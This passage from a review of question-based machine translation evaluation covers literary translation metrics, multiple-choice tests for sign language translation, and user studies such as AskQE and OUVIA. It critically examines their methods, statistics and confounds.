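Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, gave LiTransProQA an independent trial on poems, short stories and thrillers. Professional literary translators translated each text from scratch or corrected a machine translation by GPT-4o, and the uncorrected machine version completed the set. Annotators then looked at the places in each text that call for a creative solution, such as metaphors and idioms. They counted how often the translation departed from the original wording to solve the problem, which Gerrits and colleagues call a creative shift. The creativity index combines these shifts with the errors:

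CI = (creative shifts / places that call for one − (error points − praise) / words in the source) × 100

Error points weight each error by its severity, and "praise" counts the solutions that annotators marked as especially good. The table compares this index with LiTransProQA's scores, which presumably go up to about 25.

| Translation | How it was made | Creativity index | LiTransProQA |
|---|---|---|---|
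| English to Dutch | Human | 62.2 | 22.3 |
| | Corrected machine | 28.9 | 19.2 |
| | Machine | −15.9 | 21.4 |
| English to Catalan | Human | 30.0 | 14.6 |
| | Corrected machine | 15.2 | 22.1 |
| | Machine | −31.6 | 21.2 |
| Russian to Dutch | Human | 60.1 | 20.0 |
| | Corrected machine | 32.2 | 20.0 |
| | Machine | −50.8 | 20.6 |

The index ranks the human translation first and the raw machine translation last every time. LiTransProQA was meant to correct a bias toward machine translations, but it ranks the human translation first only for English to Dutch, and it scores the human Catalan translation far below the machine one.

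The trial is small, though, and each figure averages three texts of about 150 words, so one odd result can move it a lot. The professionals who marked the errors had also produced the human translations and the corrected ones, so they may have judged that work more kindly. LiTransProQA may also be weaker in Catalan and Dutch. *DITING* (2025), a benchmark for translations of web novels, groups LiTransProQA with other model-based methods that cover too few languages, have too narrow a scope or pay too little attention to style.

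Gerrits and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to mark errors in the same translations. It marked as errors 15 of the 38 solutions that the professionals had praised. It objected when a Dutch translator turned an American "second floor" into "eerste verdieping" (literally "first floor"), the Dutch term for the same storey, and when fifteen feet became five metres. LiTransProQA asks a model to judge this sort of cultural adaptation, so it relies on an ability that GPT-5.2 lacked here.

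TREQA would have trouble with the second floor too. The correct answer, taken from the English, would be "second floor", but an answerer reading the better Dutch translation would probably say "first floor". That translation would then score lower on this question than one that kept the misleading "tweede verdieping".

### Puns

Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026), in *Puns Lost in Translation*, studied English puns and their French translations. They left TREQA and LiTransProQA out of their comparison because both were made for paragraphs, and their procedures don't carry over to single sentences without context. But in one experiment they asked four models a yes/no question about each translation, as in LiTransProQA. The question was whether the French sentence contained wordplay, and they compared the models' answers with those of native French annotators.

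The annotators found wordplay in 44% of one set of translations. GPT-5.1 found it in 64%, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Llama model in 83%, and a small Qwen model in 94%. The models agreed with the annotators 49% to 70% of the time, while always answering "no" would have matched them 56% of the time. Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the models may be giving the answer the question seems to invite, or may be treating any translation of a pun as a pun. The second explanation wouldn't apply to every LiTransProQA question, but the first could, and it resembles the constant "yes" that led Zhang and colleagues to drop their questions on core meaning.

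Questions answered from the translation avoid that problem, because the answerer never has to judge whether the translation is good. But they can fail on the same puns in another way. One of the English jokes is "A skier retired because he was going downhill." A successful French version says that he couldn't manage to "remonter la pente", which means both to climb back up a slope and to recover from a bad patch. When asked why the skier retired, someone reading the English would answer "he was going downhill", while someone reading the French would answer "he couldn't get back up the slope". A literal French translation would match the English answer and get full marks, even though it loses the joke.

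Some of the researchers behind LiTransProQA have since moved towards testing understanding and creativity separately. *Beyond Reproduction*, by Zhang, Eger and colleagues, tests 23 models on passages from 11 books. One task measures how well a model understands the source text, and the other measures how creatively it translates metaphors, wordplay and similar passages.

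## A multiple-choice test for sign language translation

Sign language translation systems take a video of a signer and write a sentence in a spoken language such as German. The most common test material is weather forecasts, which are easier to test with questions than novels because nearly everything in them is a fact. Since the source is a video, metrics that take a source text as input, such as COMET, can't be used without changes. Most developers compare the output with a reference translation, usually by BLEU.

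*Beyond BLEU* replaces BLEU with multiple-choice questions on two datasets. Phoenix-2014T has 8,257 clips of interpreted weather forecasts from German television, and CSL-Daily has 20,654 clips of everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language. Both come with glosses, which are written labels for individual signs (Müller, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*). One of that paper's examples reads, in English, "CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING". Some systems learn from glosses as well as translations, but many newer ones do without glosses because experts have to write them by hand.

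### Covering the signer's hands and face

The researchers tested six systems, five trained without glosses and one, SingleStream, trained with them. They ran each system on the intact videos and again with the signer's hands and face masked in every frame. On Phoenix, the five systems without glosses averaged about 22 BLEU points out of 100 on the intact videos and still averaged 7.3 on the masked ones. That 7.3 is larger than the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst of the six systems on the intact videos.

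*Beyond BLEU* goes too far in treating the 7.3 points as what a system earns without reading any signing. The signer's arms stayed visible, and the masks followed the outline of the hands, so some handshapes may have shown through. When the researchers replaced the visual information with random noise, no system scored above 1.2. Also, points that every system earns don't affect the ranking.

Breaking down the BLEU score by word gives better evidence against the metric. When the researchers divided the credit for each matching word sequence among its words, 37% of the score came from function words such as "in" and "the". The German test sentences contain 1,155 prepositions and similar words, but their glosses contain only 57. A system that has learned typical German sentences can supply many of these words without understanding the signs. The gloss counts exaggerate the difference, though,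 because signers can show where something is by where they place a sign, and Müller and colleagues point out that glosses may omit this.

Systems can also score well by memorizing sentences. Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues (2026), in *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation*, found that about 5% of Phoenix's test sentences appear word for word in its training data. One system, GFSLT-VLP, scored 56.0 BLEU on the quarter of the test sentences most similar to the training sentences and 4.6 on the least similar quarter.

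### Questions about a few clouds

The test uses one language model, Qwen2.5 32B, to write and answer the questions. The model first extracts content units, which are short phrases, from the reference translation. The units fall into nine categories: entity, action, attribute, quantity, time, location, relation, negation and polarity. For each unit, the model writes questions, then four wrong options per question. A program shuffles the correct answer with the wrong options and adds a sixth option, "not stated".

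One German reference means "then a few cloud fields come". These are the questions the researchers print for it, in English:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| What happens with the cloud fields? | come | move away, stay, evaporate, divide |
| How many cloud fields come? | a few | many, several, one, none |
| What comes later? | cloud fields | sunshine, storm, rain, precipitation |

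The answerer sees only the candidate translation, the question and the six options. Its instructions are to accept paraphrases and to choose "not stated" if the translation doesn't give the answer. The question score is the share of questions it gets right.

"Not stated" is never the correct answer, so an answerer that chooses it gets no mark. Because the answerer never has to guess, a useless translation should score close to 0.

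If a system writes the German for "later some clouds move in", the answerer should get the first and third questions right. The second is less certain, because "some" fits "several" about as well as "a few".

### Three filters

Before using a question, the researchers put it through three checks, all carried out by the same model:

- The model must choose the correct answer when it reads the reference. If it can't, a translation has no fair chance either.
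- The model must fail to choose the correct answer when the passage is empty. This removes questions that it can answer from general knowledge or from the wording.
- The model must find only one of the five real options stated or clearly implied in the reference.

These checks, and some simpler ones on format, left 5,863 of about 10,030 questions on Phoenix (roughly nine per sentence) and 7,967 of about 12,373 on CSL-Daily (roughly seven per sentence).

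The third check uses the reference's own wording, so it can't catch the problem with "some" and "several". The empty-passage check may also miss questions that can be guessed. If the model can choose "not stated" during the check, as it can when it reads real translations, it may do so even when it could have guessed the answer.

*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version of this check on the same two datasets. Its 2,350 questions have five options, with no "not stated" option. DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to answer each question without seeing the sentence. If it answered correctly, it rewrote the wrong options and tried again. GPT-5.1 then had to get the question wrong too.

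General-purpose models produced nearly worthless translations of the videos and scored between 5.5% and 7.4%. Testa and colleagues call this chance level, but blind guessing among five options would give 20%. The scores were probably lower because the filter kept only questions that DeepSeek had guessed wrongly, and DeepSeek, which also answered the questions in the final test, repeated many of its wrong guesses.

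### Coverage and cost

To measure how much of each reference the questions cover, the researchers counted how many of its content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, reappear in the questions or correct answers. The share was 88.6% on Phoenix and 94.6% on CSL-Daily. This overstates how much the questions test, because the answerer is already given any word that appears only in a question. The correct answers alone contain about 74% of the content words on Phoenix and 82% on CSL-Daily. But they include more than 90% of the numbers on Phoenix, which matters for temperatures.

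Writing and filtering the questions took 22 to 24 minutes per dataset on one graphics card, and testing each additional system took two or three minutes. The questions don't depend on the candidate translations, so a developer can reuse them for later systems and compare the scores, which isn't possible with TREQA's candidate-aware questions.

### Paraphrases and swapped rivers

The researchers validated the method on written text, where they had several versions of the same sentence and human judgements to compare it with. One collection has about 2,000 news sentences from WMT's 2019 contest, each with three or four German versions that mean the same thing. They took one version as the reference, scored the others against it, and measured stability as

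stability = (P − U) / S

Stability is (P − U) / S, where P is the average score of the paraphrases, U is the average score of unrelated sentences, and S is how much the scores typically vary among paraphrases of the same sentence. For BLEU, P − U was 16.5 points and S was 7.7, so its stability was 2.1. The question score's stability was 12.5. On a smaller collection from the 2021 contest, stability was 3.1 for BLEU and 23.0 for the question score.

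The question score's advantage probably comes mainly from a much larger gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences. The score may still change noticeably when the wording does. P − U can't exceed 100 points, so a ratio of 12.5 allows S to be as high as 8, about the same as for BLEU. If paraphrases score around 90 and unrelated sentences around 0, S is about 7.

The researchers also used PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs in seven languages. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, but only some pairs are paraphrases. In the others, swapped words change the meaning. Given a random pair of each kind, the question score is higher for the paraphrase 83% of the time, compared with 61% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

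However, the English sentences with a changed meaning still score 55.7% on average, against 95.4% for true paraphrases. The swap usually affects only one or two parts of the sentence, so most questions keep their answers. For example, in one reference, the Tabaci River is a tributary of the River Leurda in Romania. A candidate that swapped the rivers would probably get five or six of the eight questions for that sentence wrong, because nearly all of them are about which river flows into which. A longer sentence with the same mistake would have many more questions about other things. One of the eight questions is also a rewording of another, so one fact can count twice.

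On film subtitles that people had rated for similarity, the question score had a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for BLEU. The researchers also compared both metrics with human rankings of text translation systems from past WMT contests, using only systems with low BLEU scores. The question score did at least as well as BLEU in nearly every year, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. None of these tests involved signing, so there is no direct evidence that the question score agrees with signers' judgements of sign language translations.

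### Five systems too close to call

The researchers ran all six systems themselves from published model files. The table shows the BLEU and question scores out of 100.

| System | Phoenix, BLEU | Phoenix, questions | CSL-Daily, BLEU | CSL-Daily, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream (with glosses) | 23.5 | 65.5 | 28.2 | 61.6 |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| Fla-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0 | 16.9 | 41.2 |
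| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8 | 10.9 | 21.2 |
| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5 | 10.9 | 22.7 |
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6 | 7.0 | 11.6 |

On Phoenix, the question scores of the five systems trained without glosses are within 3.6 points of one another. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way, and all five intervals overlap, so *Beyond BLEU* concludes that the systems can't be told apart. This is cautious, because overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. All the systems translated the same sentences, so comparing them sentence by sentence would remove much of the variation and might show a difference between CiCo and C2RL.

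The uncertainty in the scores comes mainly from the choice of test sentences. The researchers generated the questions and answers ten times, and about a quarter of the questions changed from one run to the next. But each system's score on Phoenix typically varied by only 0.17 to 0.34 points, and the order of the systems never changed. On a common scale, the choice of test sentences caused three to nine times as much uncertainty as regenerating the questions and answers. Adding sentences would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than writing more questions about the same 641 sentences.

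SingleStream leads the next system by 9.3 points on Phoenix, although its BLEU score is a tenth of a point below CiCo's. On CSL-Daily both metrics show a large lead. BLEU's failure on Phoenix may also be specific to these rebuilt versions of the systems. SingleStream's published BLEU score there is 27.6, compared with 23.5 for the rebuilt version, and C2RL's is 26.8, compared with 21.2. Because published scores come from different training and evaluation set-ups, Sincan, Low and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recent systems in a single codebase in *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation*. The five systems without glosses in the table come from their work.

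Two other studies also found better results for a system trained with glosses. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) compared TwoStream-SLT, the fuller system from which SingleStream derives, with three systems trained without glosses. A language model judged 24 of TwoStream-SLT's 642 translations to be complete fabrications, compared with 59 to 177 for each of the others. *Grounding or Guessing?* (Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that a system trained without glosses relied less on the video than TwoStream-SLT did. But all three studies use the same family of systems to represent training with glosses, so some other feature of that family's design could explain the better results.

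Systems trained without glosses also differ from one another more than the Phoenix results suggest. Testa and colleagues tested two others, MMSTL and SpaMo, on Phoenix. MMSTL scored 75.2% on their questions and SpaMo 68.5%, although their published BLEU scores are only 1.4 points apart. On CSL-Daily, MMSTL scored 25.3% on the questions about numbers, which would match 21 correct answers out of 83.

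### What questions still reward

The question score depends less on remembered sentences than BLEU does. On the 31 Phoenix test sentences that also appear in the training data, the average BLEU score is 52.5, compared with 21.4 on the rest. The question scores are 79.7 and 57.1. Some of the gap in question scores may reflect better translations, because the repeated sentences are short and may be easier to translate.

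But systems can still get credit for guessing when they are scored with questions. When the researchers replaced the visual information with noise, the systems kept 8% to 15% of their question scores on Phoenix, compared with 5% or less of their BLEU scores. A plausible sentence about rain in the north will sometimes match the real forecast and lead to correct answers.

With only the hands masked, the systems kept 64% to 80% of their question scores on Phoenix, but only 4% to 16% on CSL-Daily. The researchers suspect that Phoenix's narrow subject makes its forecasts easy to guess. Another possible reason is that signers often mouth words and their faces were still visible, so some of the remaining score may reflect real reading of the video.

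### The interpreter's omissions

The questions come from the reference translation, which on Phoenix is the text of the spoken forecast. Interpreters signed that forecast live, and Müller and colleagues report that the interpreters sometimes left information out to keep up. If the forecast mentions wind and the interpreter skips it, a perfect translation of the signing loses every question about the wind, while a system that guesses "wind" gains the marks. SingleStream's score of 65.5 therefore doesn't mean that it conveyed about two-thirds of what the interpreter signed. The study doesn't include a fluent signer's translations of the same videos, which would show what score is achievable.

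Like MTEQA's questions from the reference, these questions will miss most of what a system invents. This is a serious gap in sign language translation, where systems are known to fabricate content.

*Beyond BLEU* compares its question score only with BLEU. Other metrics are also robust to rewording. When Yazdani and colleagues had a language model paraphrase four systems' translations of Phoenix, every BLEU score fell by more than half. But BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a candidate with a reference, gave all four systems slightly higher scores. GEMBA, which asks a language model for a score out of 100, also gave them slightly higher scores when averaged over four language models.

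Yazdani and colleagues suspect that these metrics are too lenient with fluent mistakes. In one example, the reference says that the weather will gradually calm down over the weekend, but the system's translation describes calm, fairly dry winter weather. GEMBA scored this translation 65 and a paraphrase with the same errors 85. Questions might catch such errors better than BLEURT or GEMBA, but we can't tell without a direct comparison.

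In a small human check, one judge examined 200 questions from four datasets and found 96% usable. Without seeing any text, the judge answered 15% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among six options. When shown the reference, the judge agreed with the answer key 98% of the time. About one question in ten had some flaw in its answer options.

The judge also answered 50 questions from real system translations and agreed with the model on 46. On the other four, the judge chose "not stated" and the model chose an answer. Three of those answers matched the key and earned a mark. For one of these, the reference had snow down to middle elevations, but the translation put the snow above about 400 metres. Three undeserved marks in 50 would add 6 points to a score out of 100, although with so few questions the true figure could be much higher or lower. These translations all came from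 a system trained without glosses, so the check can't show whether SingleStream benefits as much.

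## Two studies of people who cannot read the translation they send

People who can't read a translation have little basis for deciding whether to send it, and AskQE is meant to help them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors had to retrace a fictional Spanish speaker's steps through the building, using her messages and English translations of them. In one message she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, which describes a patterned floor. The translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which fits a wall of sticky notes elsewhere in the museum. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any of the errors, even when the English was clumsy. They often relied on a bad translation because they had no way to check it, not because they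 believed it.

Unlike these visitors, a sender cannot read the translation, and researchers have tried several aids to help. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested physicians on translated discharge instructions from emergency departments. Quality estimation helped the physicians judge when to rely on a translation, and backtranslation helped them find critical errors. But in a 2021 experiment, backtranslation made people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. Neither experiment tested question answering.

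### Four aids for an English speaker

In *Should I Share this Translation*, the researchers who built AskQE asked 73 English speakers in the United States to imagine having a Spanish-speaking neighbour who couldn't read official COVID-19 advice in English. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations. For each pair, they chose between "Safe to share as-is" and "Needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the same pair with an extra aid and decided again. Each person had one of four aids throughout, assigned at random:

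- Error highlights. xCOMET marked suspect words in the Spanish text, with colours for minor, major and critical errors.
- A model's explanation. Llama-3 70B assessed the translation in under three sentences.
- Backtranslation. Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- A question table. AskQE wrote questions about the English sentence, 2.65 on average, and showed the answers from the original beside those from the backtranslation.

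One participant failed both attention checks, which left 72 people, or 18 for each aid.

The researchers calculated accuracy and a score that also uses confidence. A correct decision scores the stated confidence divided by 5, and a wrong decision scores the negative of that, so a decision made with a confidence of 4 scores 0.8 if right and −0.8 if wrong. The average score can range from −1 to 1. The researchers also counted how often people switched from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid (over-reliance) and how often they stuck with a wrong decision (under-reliance).

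| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence-weighted score before | Confidence-weighted score after | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 0.156 | 0.239 | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 0.232 | 0.353 | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 0.188 | 0.388 | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 0.282 | 0.488 | 7.8% | 15.3% |

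Accuracy rose significantly with every aid except the highlights. The reported gains of 9.31% for the explanation, 18.7% for backtranslation and 16.1% for the question table are relative to each group's starting accuracy. In percentage points, they are 5.9, 11.3 and 10.6. Accuracy rose 5.4 points with the highlights, almost as much as with the explanation, so it doesn't mean much that only the explanation's gain was significant.

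People with the question table made the most accurate decisions, but they were also the most accurate before they saw it. Their lead over the backtranslation group was 5.6 points before the aids and 4.9 points after. Each group made 360 decisions and corrected 68 wrong ones. The question table group also reversed 28 right decisions, and the backtranslation group reversed 26. The researchers found no significant difference between the two aids, which is consistent with these counts. The question table is made from the backtranslation, so it can't reveal anything that a careful reader of the backtranslation would miss. It also took nearly three times as long to generate and needed eight graphics processors.

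The researchers report that the question table was significantly better than the explanation (by 7.2 points) and the highlights (by 11.8 points). Their standard error for the question table is 0.022, which is what 360 unrelated decisions would give, but these decisions came from 18 people, some of whom are better at the task than others. The 95% intervals in the paper's appendix are much wider and appear to be based on the number of people rather than decisions. They run from 68.3% to 84.7% for the question table and from 63.1% to 75.6% for the explanation. By these intervals, the lead over the explanation is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. The lead over the highlights is about two standard errors, which is borderline.

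### Approving the bad translations

Overall accuracy hides which mistake people made, and sharing a bad translation is usually worse than holding back a good one. Before they had any aid, participants approved 73% of the good translations and held back 51% of the bad ones, so for the bad ones they did no better than tossing a coin. These are the results with the aids:

| Aid | Good translations approved | Bad translations held back |
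|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Model's explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

With the question table, people still approved 31% of the bad translations. They caught almost exactly as many bad translations with the explanation, but the explanation also led them to hold back more good ones. The question table's advantage is therefore fewer false alarms.

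Participants then rated how much mental burden the aid caused, from 1 to 7. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again. The researchers call the last rating trust.

| Aid | Mental burden | Helpfulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 4.94 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Model's explanation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| Backtranslation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Question table | 4.00 | 4.39 | 4.22 |

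The question table had the best ratings for burden and trust, but only narrowly. With 18 people per group, the difference between 4.06 and 4.00 is one person giving a rating one point lower. The explanation, backtranslation and the question table tied for helpfulness, and only the highlights were clearly unpopular. One participant called them useless because they didn't explain what the highlighted Spanish words meant.

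Highlights may work better on text that the user can read. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) played French speech to 45 people and showed them English machine translations. A language model would answer a multiple-choice question about each of the 16 passages from the English text. Participants could have a professional retranslate any sentence before the model answered. They earned up to 12 points if the model answered correctly, with fewer points for each retranslated sentence, and lost 6 points if it answered incorrectly.

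A third of the participants saw highlighted errors in the English, and the model answered 70.0% of their questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for people with no aid. But their average final score was the lowest, at 38.5 compared with 46.9 for people with no aid, because they often retranslated whatever was highlighted, which lowered their score. People who saw a transcript of the French did better, with 68.0% of questions right and a score of 49.8. Groups of 15 are too small to rank the aids reliably, but highlights seem to encourage people to follow the program instead of working out which errors matter. Han and colleagues gave xCOMET a correct English version of the speech, which ordinary users wouldn't have, so the highlights were probably better than they would be in practice.

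### Twenty clear cases

The Spanish translations came from ContraTICO, a dataset of planted errors that the same researchers had built to develop AskQE. Five bilingual people judged whether 40 of the translations were safe to share, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.449). The researchers kept the 20 translations with the highest agreement, ten labelled safe and ten as needing review.

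Choosing clear cases gives each decision a defensible correct answer, but it makes the task easier than real life, where bilinguals would disagree about many translations. The labels for the bad translations are also less certain than those for the good ones. All five bilinguals agreed on the good ones, but on average only four of the five wanted a bad one reviewed, so a participant who approved a bad translation made the same choice as about one bilingual in five.

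The mix of errors suits AskQE. Six of the ten bad translations have an altered meaning, the kind of error that AskQE detected most clearly in its own tests. Two have omissions, one has a harmful addition and one has a change of intensity. AskQE barely separated the last two kinds from harmless errors, but with one example of each, the study can't show whether people do any better. Five of the ten good translations have no errors, and the other five have a word replaced by a synonym, a different word order or a misspelling. Real translation systems make subtler mistakes, and in AskQE's own tests on real biomedical translations, its scores for serious and trivial errors were much closer together.

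Half of the 20 translations were bad, far more than a decent system would produce for simple public health advice. Suppose only 10 in 100 are bad and people with the question table behave as they did in the study. They would approve about 76 of the 90 good translations and hold back about 7 of the 10 bad ones, so about 83 of their 100 decisions would be right. Someone who shared everything would be right 90 times, but would send ten bad translations instead of three. Whether the question table is worth using therefore depends on whether stopping about seven bad translations justifies about 14 unnecessary reviews, which accuracy on a balanced set doesn't measure.

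### Orange and blue answers

The researchers call highlights and explanations explicit feedback, because the user gets a verdict, and backtranslations and question tables implicit feedback, because users compare texts and judge for themselves. They conclude that implicit feedback works better. But their question table also included a verdict, because it showed the two answers to a question in orange if they were the same or very similar and in blue otherwise. The program ignored punctuation, capital letters, spacing and articles when it compared the words in the answers.

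At least some people relied on the colours. One wrote, "If the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again". Another liked the colours because they showed which answers differed, for example when one version described something as mild and the other as severe. Nobody saw the question table without colours or a backtranslation with its differences coloured, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the colours.

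Because the program compares words, it would presumably show "10 milligrams" and "10 mg" in blue. A user who only looks for blue, and doesn't read the answers to see that they match, will ask for a needless review. After a few such false alarms, the user may ignore blue altogether.

In this study, a language model wrote the questions and answered them, and a simple program marked the answers. People saw only the result. The second study also used a model to write the questions, but people answered them and marked the answers.

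### OUVIA: a request, a reader and a validator

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, studied speech translation from English to Portuguese. They chose Portugal as the setting because many immigrants there rely on English. Each exchange has four phases:

1. A sender reads out a request of 40 to 60 words in English and records it. In one, the sender tells a pharmacist about five days of allergy symptoms, despite taking a 10 mg cetirizine tablet every morning, and asks for something stronger.
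2. A speech translation system turns the recording into Portuguese text. A native Portuguese speaker, the receiver, reads it and answers up to ten open questions about it.
3. A bilingual validator marks each answer right or wrong. The validator also rates the translation from 0 to 100 for meaning and grammar.
4. The sender rates the translation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions in English from the original request and translated them into Portuguese. It was instructed to ask about details whose mistranslation could cause harm or confusion, such as symptoms, doses, dates and negations. One of the researchers checked 200 questions and found only one that was arguably unanswerable. Receivers could also flag a question as unanswerable, and the validator could accept that as correct. The question score is the share of answers that the validator marked right. With about eight questions per exchange,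 one wrong answer lowers the score by about 0.12.

The senders rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they were satisfied with the translation, trusted it to convey their message, and would use it in a real situation. Factor analysis showed that the three ratings were nearly interchangeable, so the researchers averaged them into one usability score. They counted a translation as usable if it scored at least 4.

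Senders gave every translation this rating twice. The first time, they saw only their own request and a Portuguese text they couldn't read. They rated the translation again after seeing the receiver's answers and the validator's marks and rating.

The study has 1,738 exchanges recorded by 174 senders. The 60 receivers and 69 validators were crowd workers, not professional translators. Recording and rating were six days apart on average, and about a fifth of the senders dropped out in between, so new participants rated 380 of the exchanges. Their ratings did not differ noticeably from the original senders'.

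### About half the exchanges are usable

Senders judged about half of the exchanges usable. Here are the average ratings for each group of senders, on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Senders | Before seeing the results | After seeing the results | Share usable (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 66% |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 49% |
| Native Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 | 43% |

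The "about half" figure depends heavily on the choice of systems and requests. Voxtral Small and a combination of Whisper for transcription and Tower+ for translation scored about 0.7 points higher than DeSTA2, and Phi 4 Multimodal was no better than DeSTA2. The researchers picked one of these four systems at random for each recording, so about half of the exchanges went through the two weaker ones. All four use open-weight models that are at least a year old, and none is a leading commercial system.

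Language models wrote two-thirds of the requests, under instructions to pack in names, numbers and technical terms. Senders rated these requests lower than those adapted from customer service dialogues. But Attanasio and colleagues point out that the senders read prepared text in quiet rooms, without hesitations, which probably made the systems look better than they would in a busy pharmacy.

The gaps between groups are partly gaps in translation quality. The validators' ratings averaged 76.4 out of 100 for White American men and 62.7 for Hindi-speaking men. The systems had to recognise the speech as well as translate it, and they evidently did worse with the Hindi speakers' English. But the groups also rated translations differently before they knew anything about the quality. White Americans started 0.3 points above Hindi speakers and 0.38 above Black Americans.

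When the researchers adjusted for this first rating and for the system, topic and type of request, the differences between language groups were no longer significant on their own. One difference remained among women, where White Americans averaged 4.18 and Hindi speakers 3.69. Validators rated Hindi-speaking women's translations higher than Hindi-speaking men's, yet the women rated usability lower. The researchers don't explain this, but it suggests that the usability score depends on the person as well as on the translation.

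### Does the question score predict usability?

Attanasio and colleagues measured how closely several quality scores followed the senders' final usability ratings. The correlation in this table is Spearman's, which compares the exchanges' ranking by quality score with their ranking by usability rating. The effect is the estimated change in usability when a score goes from the worst to the best value in the data, with the system, the topic and the sender's first rating held constant.

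| Score | Did senders see it before the final rating? | Correlation with usability | Effect on usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question score | Yes | 0.63 | 2.94 |
| Validator's rating | Yes | 0.56 | 2.11 |
| xCOMET | No | 0.49 | 1.94 |
| COMET | No | 0.42 | 2.85 |

Among the learned metrics, xCOMET had the highest correlation and COMET the lowest. The question score had a higher correlation than any of these metrics or the validator's rating. By this estimate, one wrong answer in eight lowers the usability rating by a little under 0.4 points.

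The effect sizes are less clear-cut. COMET's effect is almost as large as the question score's, although its correlation is much lower. The effect covers a score's whole range, so a few extremely bad translations can make it large even if the score orders the rest poorly.

The researchers therefore split the exchanges into thirds by the validator's rating and estimated the effects again. In the best third, the question score's effect was 3.06, compared with 0.65 to 1.35 for the learned metrics and 0.32 for the validator's rating. They conclude that question scores still separate more usable from less usable translations when all of them are fairly good. This is plausible, because a fluent translation with one wrong number can get a high score from a learned metric and still lead to a wrong answer to a question. But exchanges in the same third have similar validator ratings by design, so the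 small effect of that rating doesn't mean much.

### Could the display explain the link?

The senders didn't know Portuguese, and just before their final rating they saw which questions the receiver had got wrong. They had almost no other evidence of the translation's quality. If a sender sees that the receiver misunderstood three of eight details and then gives the translation a low rating, the question score will correlate with the rating whether or not it measures translation quality better than COMET. The two scores the senders saw also had the two highest correlations, as one would expect if seeing them explained much of the result.

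Attanasio and colleagues address this in their limitations section. They note that the senders also saw the validator's rating, which correlates less with usability, and argue from this that the question score must predict usability because it tests specific information, not merely because the senders saw it. This is a fair argument against the idea that any score shown to senders would have done equally well, but it doesn't justify the comparison with learned metrics, because the senders never saw a COMET score.

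The two displays may also have differed in how persuasive they were. A list that includes a wrong dose or date is easier to understand than a rating of 70 out of 100, so senders may have given it more weight. That would be a useful finding about how to present quality information, because it would mean that people find question results meaningful, but it wouldn't show which score best predicts whether a translation works.

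The learned metrics' correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 probably have a similar explanation. Senders hadn't seen these metrics and couldn't read the translations, so the metrics would correlate with the final ratings mainly because they partly agree with the results senders did see. Surface clues, such as a name or number missing from the Portuguese text, may also raise the correlations a little.

The first ratings would be a better test, because senders gave them before seeing any results. They averaged between 3.68 and 4.06 and varied less than the final ratings, so senders thought fairly well of most translations before they could check them. After senders saw the results, the averages fell by about 0.2 points for both American groups and by 0.4 for Hindi speakers, whose translations the validators had rated worst. The ratings seem to have moved in the right direction, which is some evidence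 that the results help people judge. But the researchers don't report how well the question score or any other score correlates with the first ratings. If that correlation is close to zero, the question score predicts usability only after senders have seen the results.

Someone could check this without running a new study. *Data collected for the paper "Ouvia"* (Attanasio, 2026) lists the dataset's contents, including the question score, the validator's rating, the learned metrics' scores and both sets of usability ratings for every exchange. Access is restricted because the recordings contain people's voices, but researchers can apply for it. A stronger test would be a new experiment in which some senders see the question results, some see only the validator's rating and some see a COMET score.

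Even then, usability would remain the sender's opinion. Nobody observed whether a pharmacist who read the Portuguese would have handed over the right medicine. The receivers' answers are closer to that outcome than the senders' ratings, since they show what a Portuguese reader understood. But no receiver read a human translation, so the answers have the same weakness as the older reading tests that lacked a control. Some wrong answers will therefore be due to the receiver or to a badly translated question.

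The researchers suggest using a question score of about 0.91 or a COMET score of about 0.82 as a benchmark for deploying a system. These are the average scores of the exchanges that senders rated 4 or higher. Many usable translations must fall below that average, and some unusable ones may be above it, so it isn't suitable as a pass mark. A score of 0.91 also allows roughly one wrong answer in eleven, and in the pharmacy request the wrong answer could be about the dose.

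## What question scores and adequacy scores each miss

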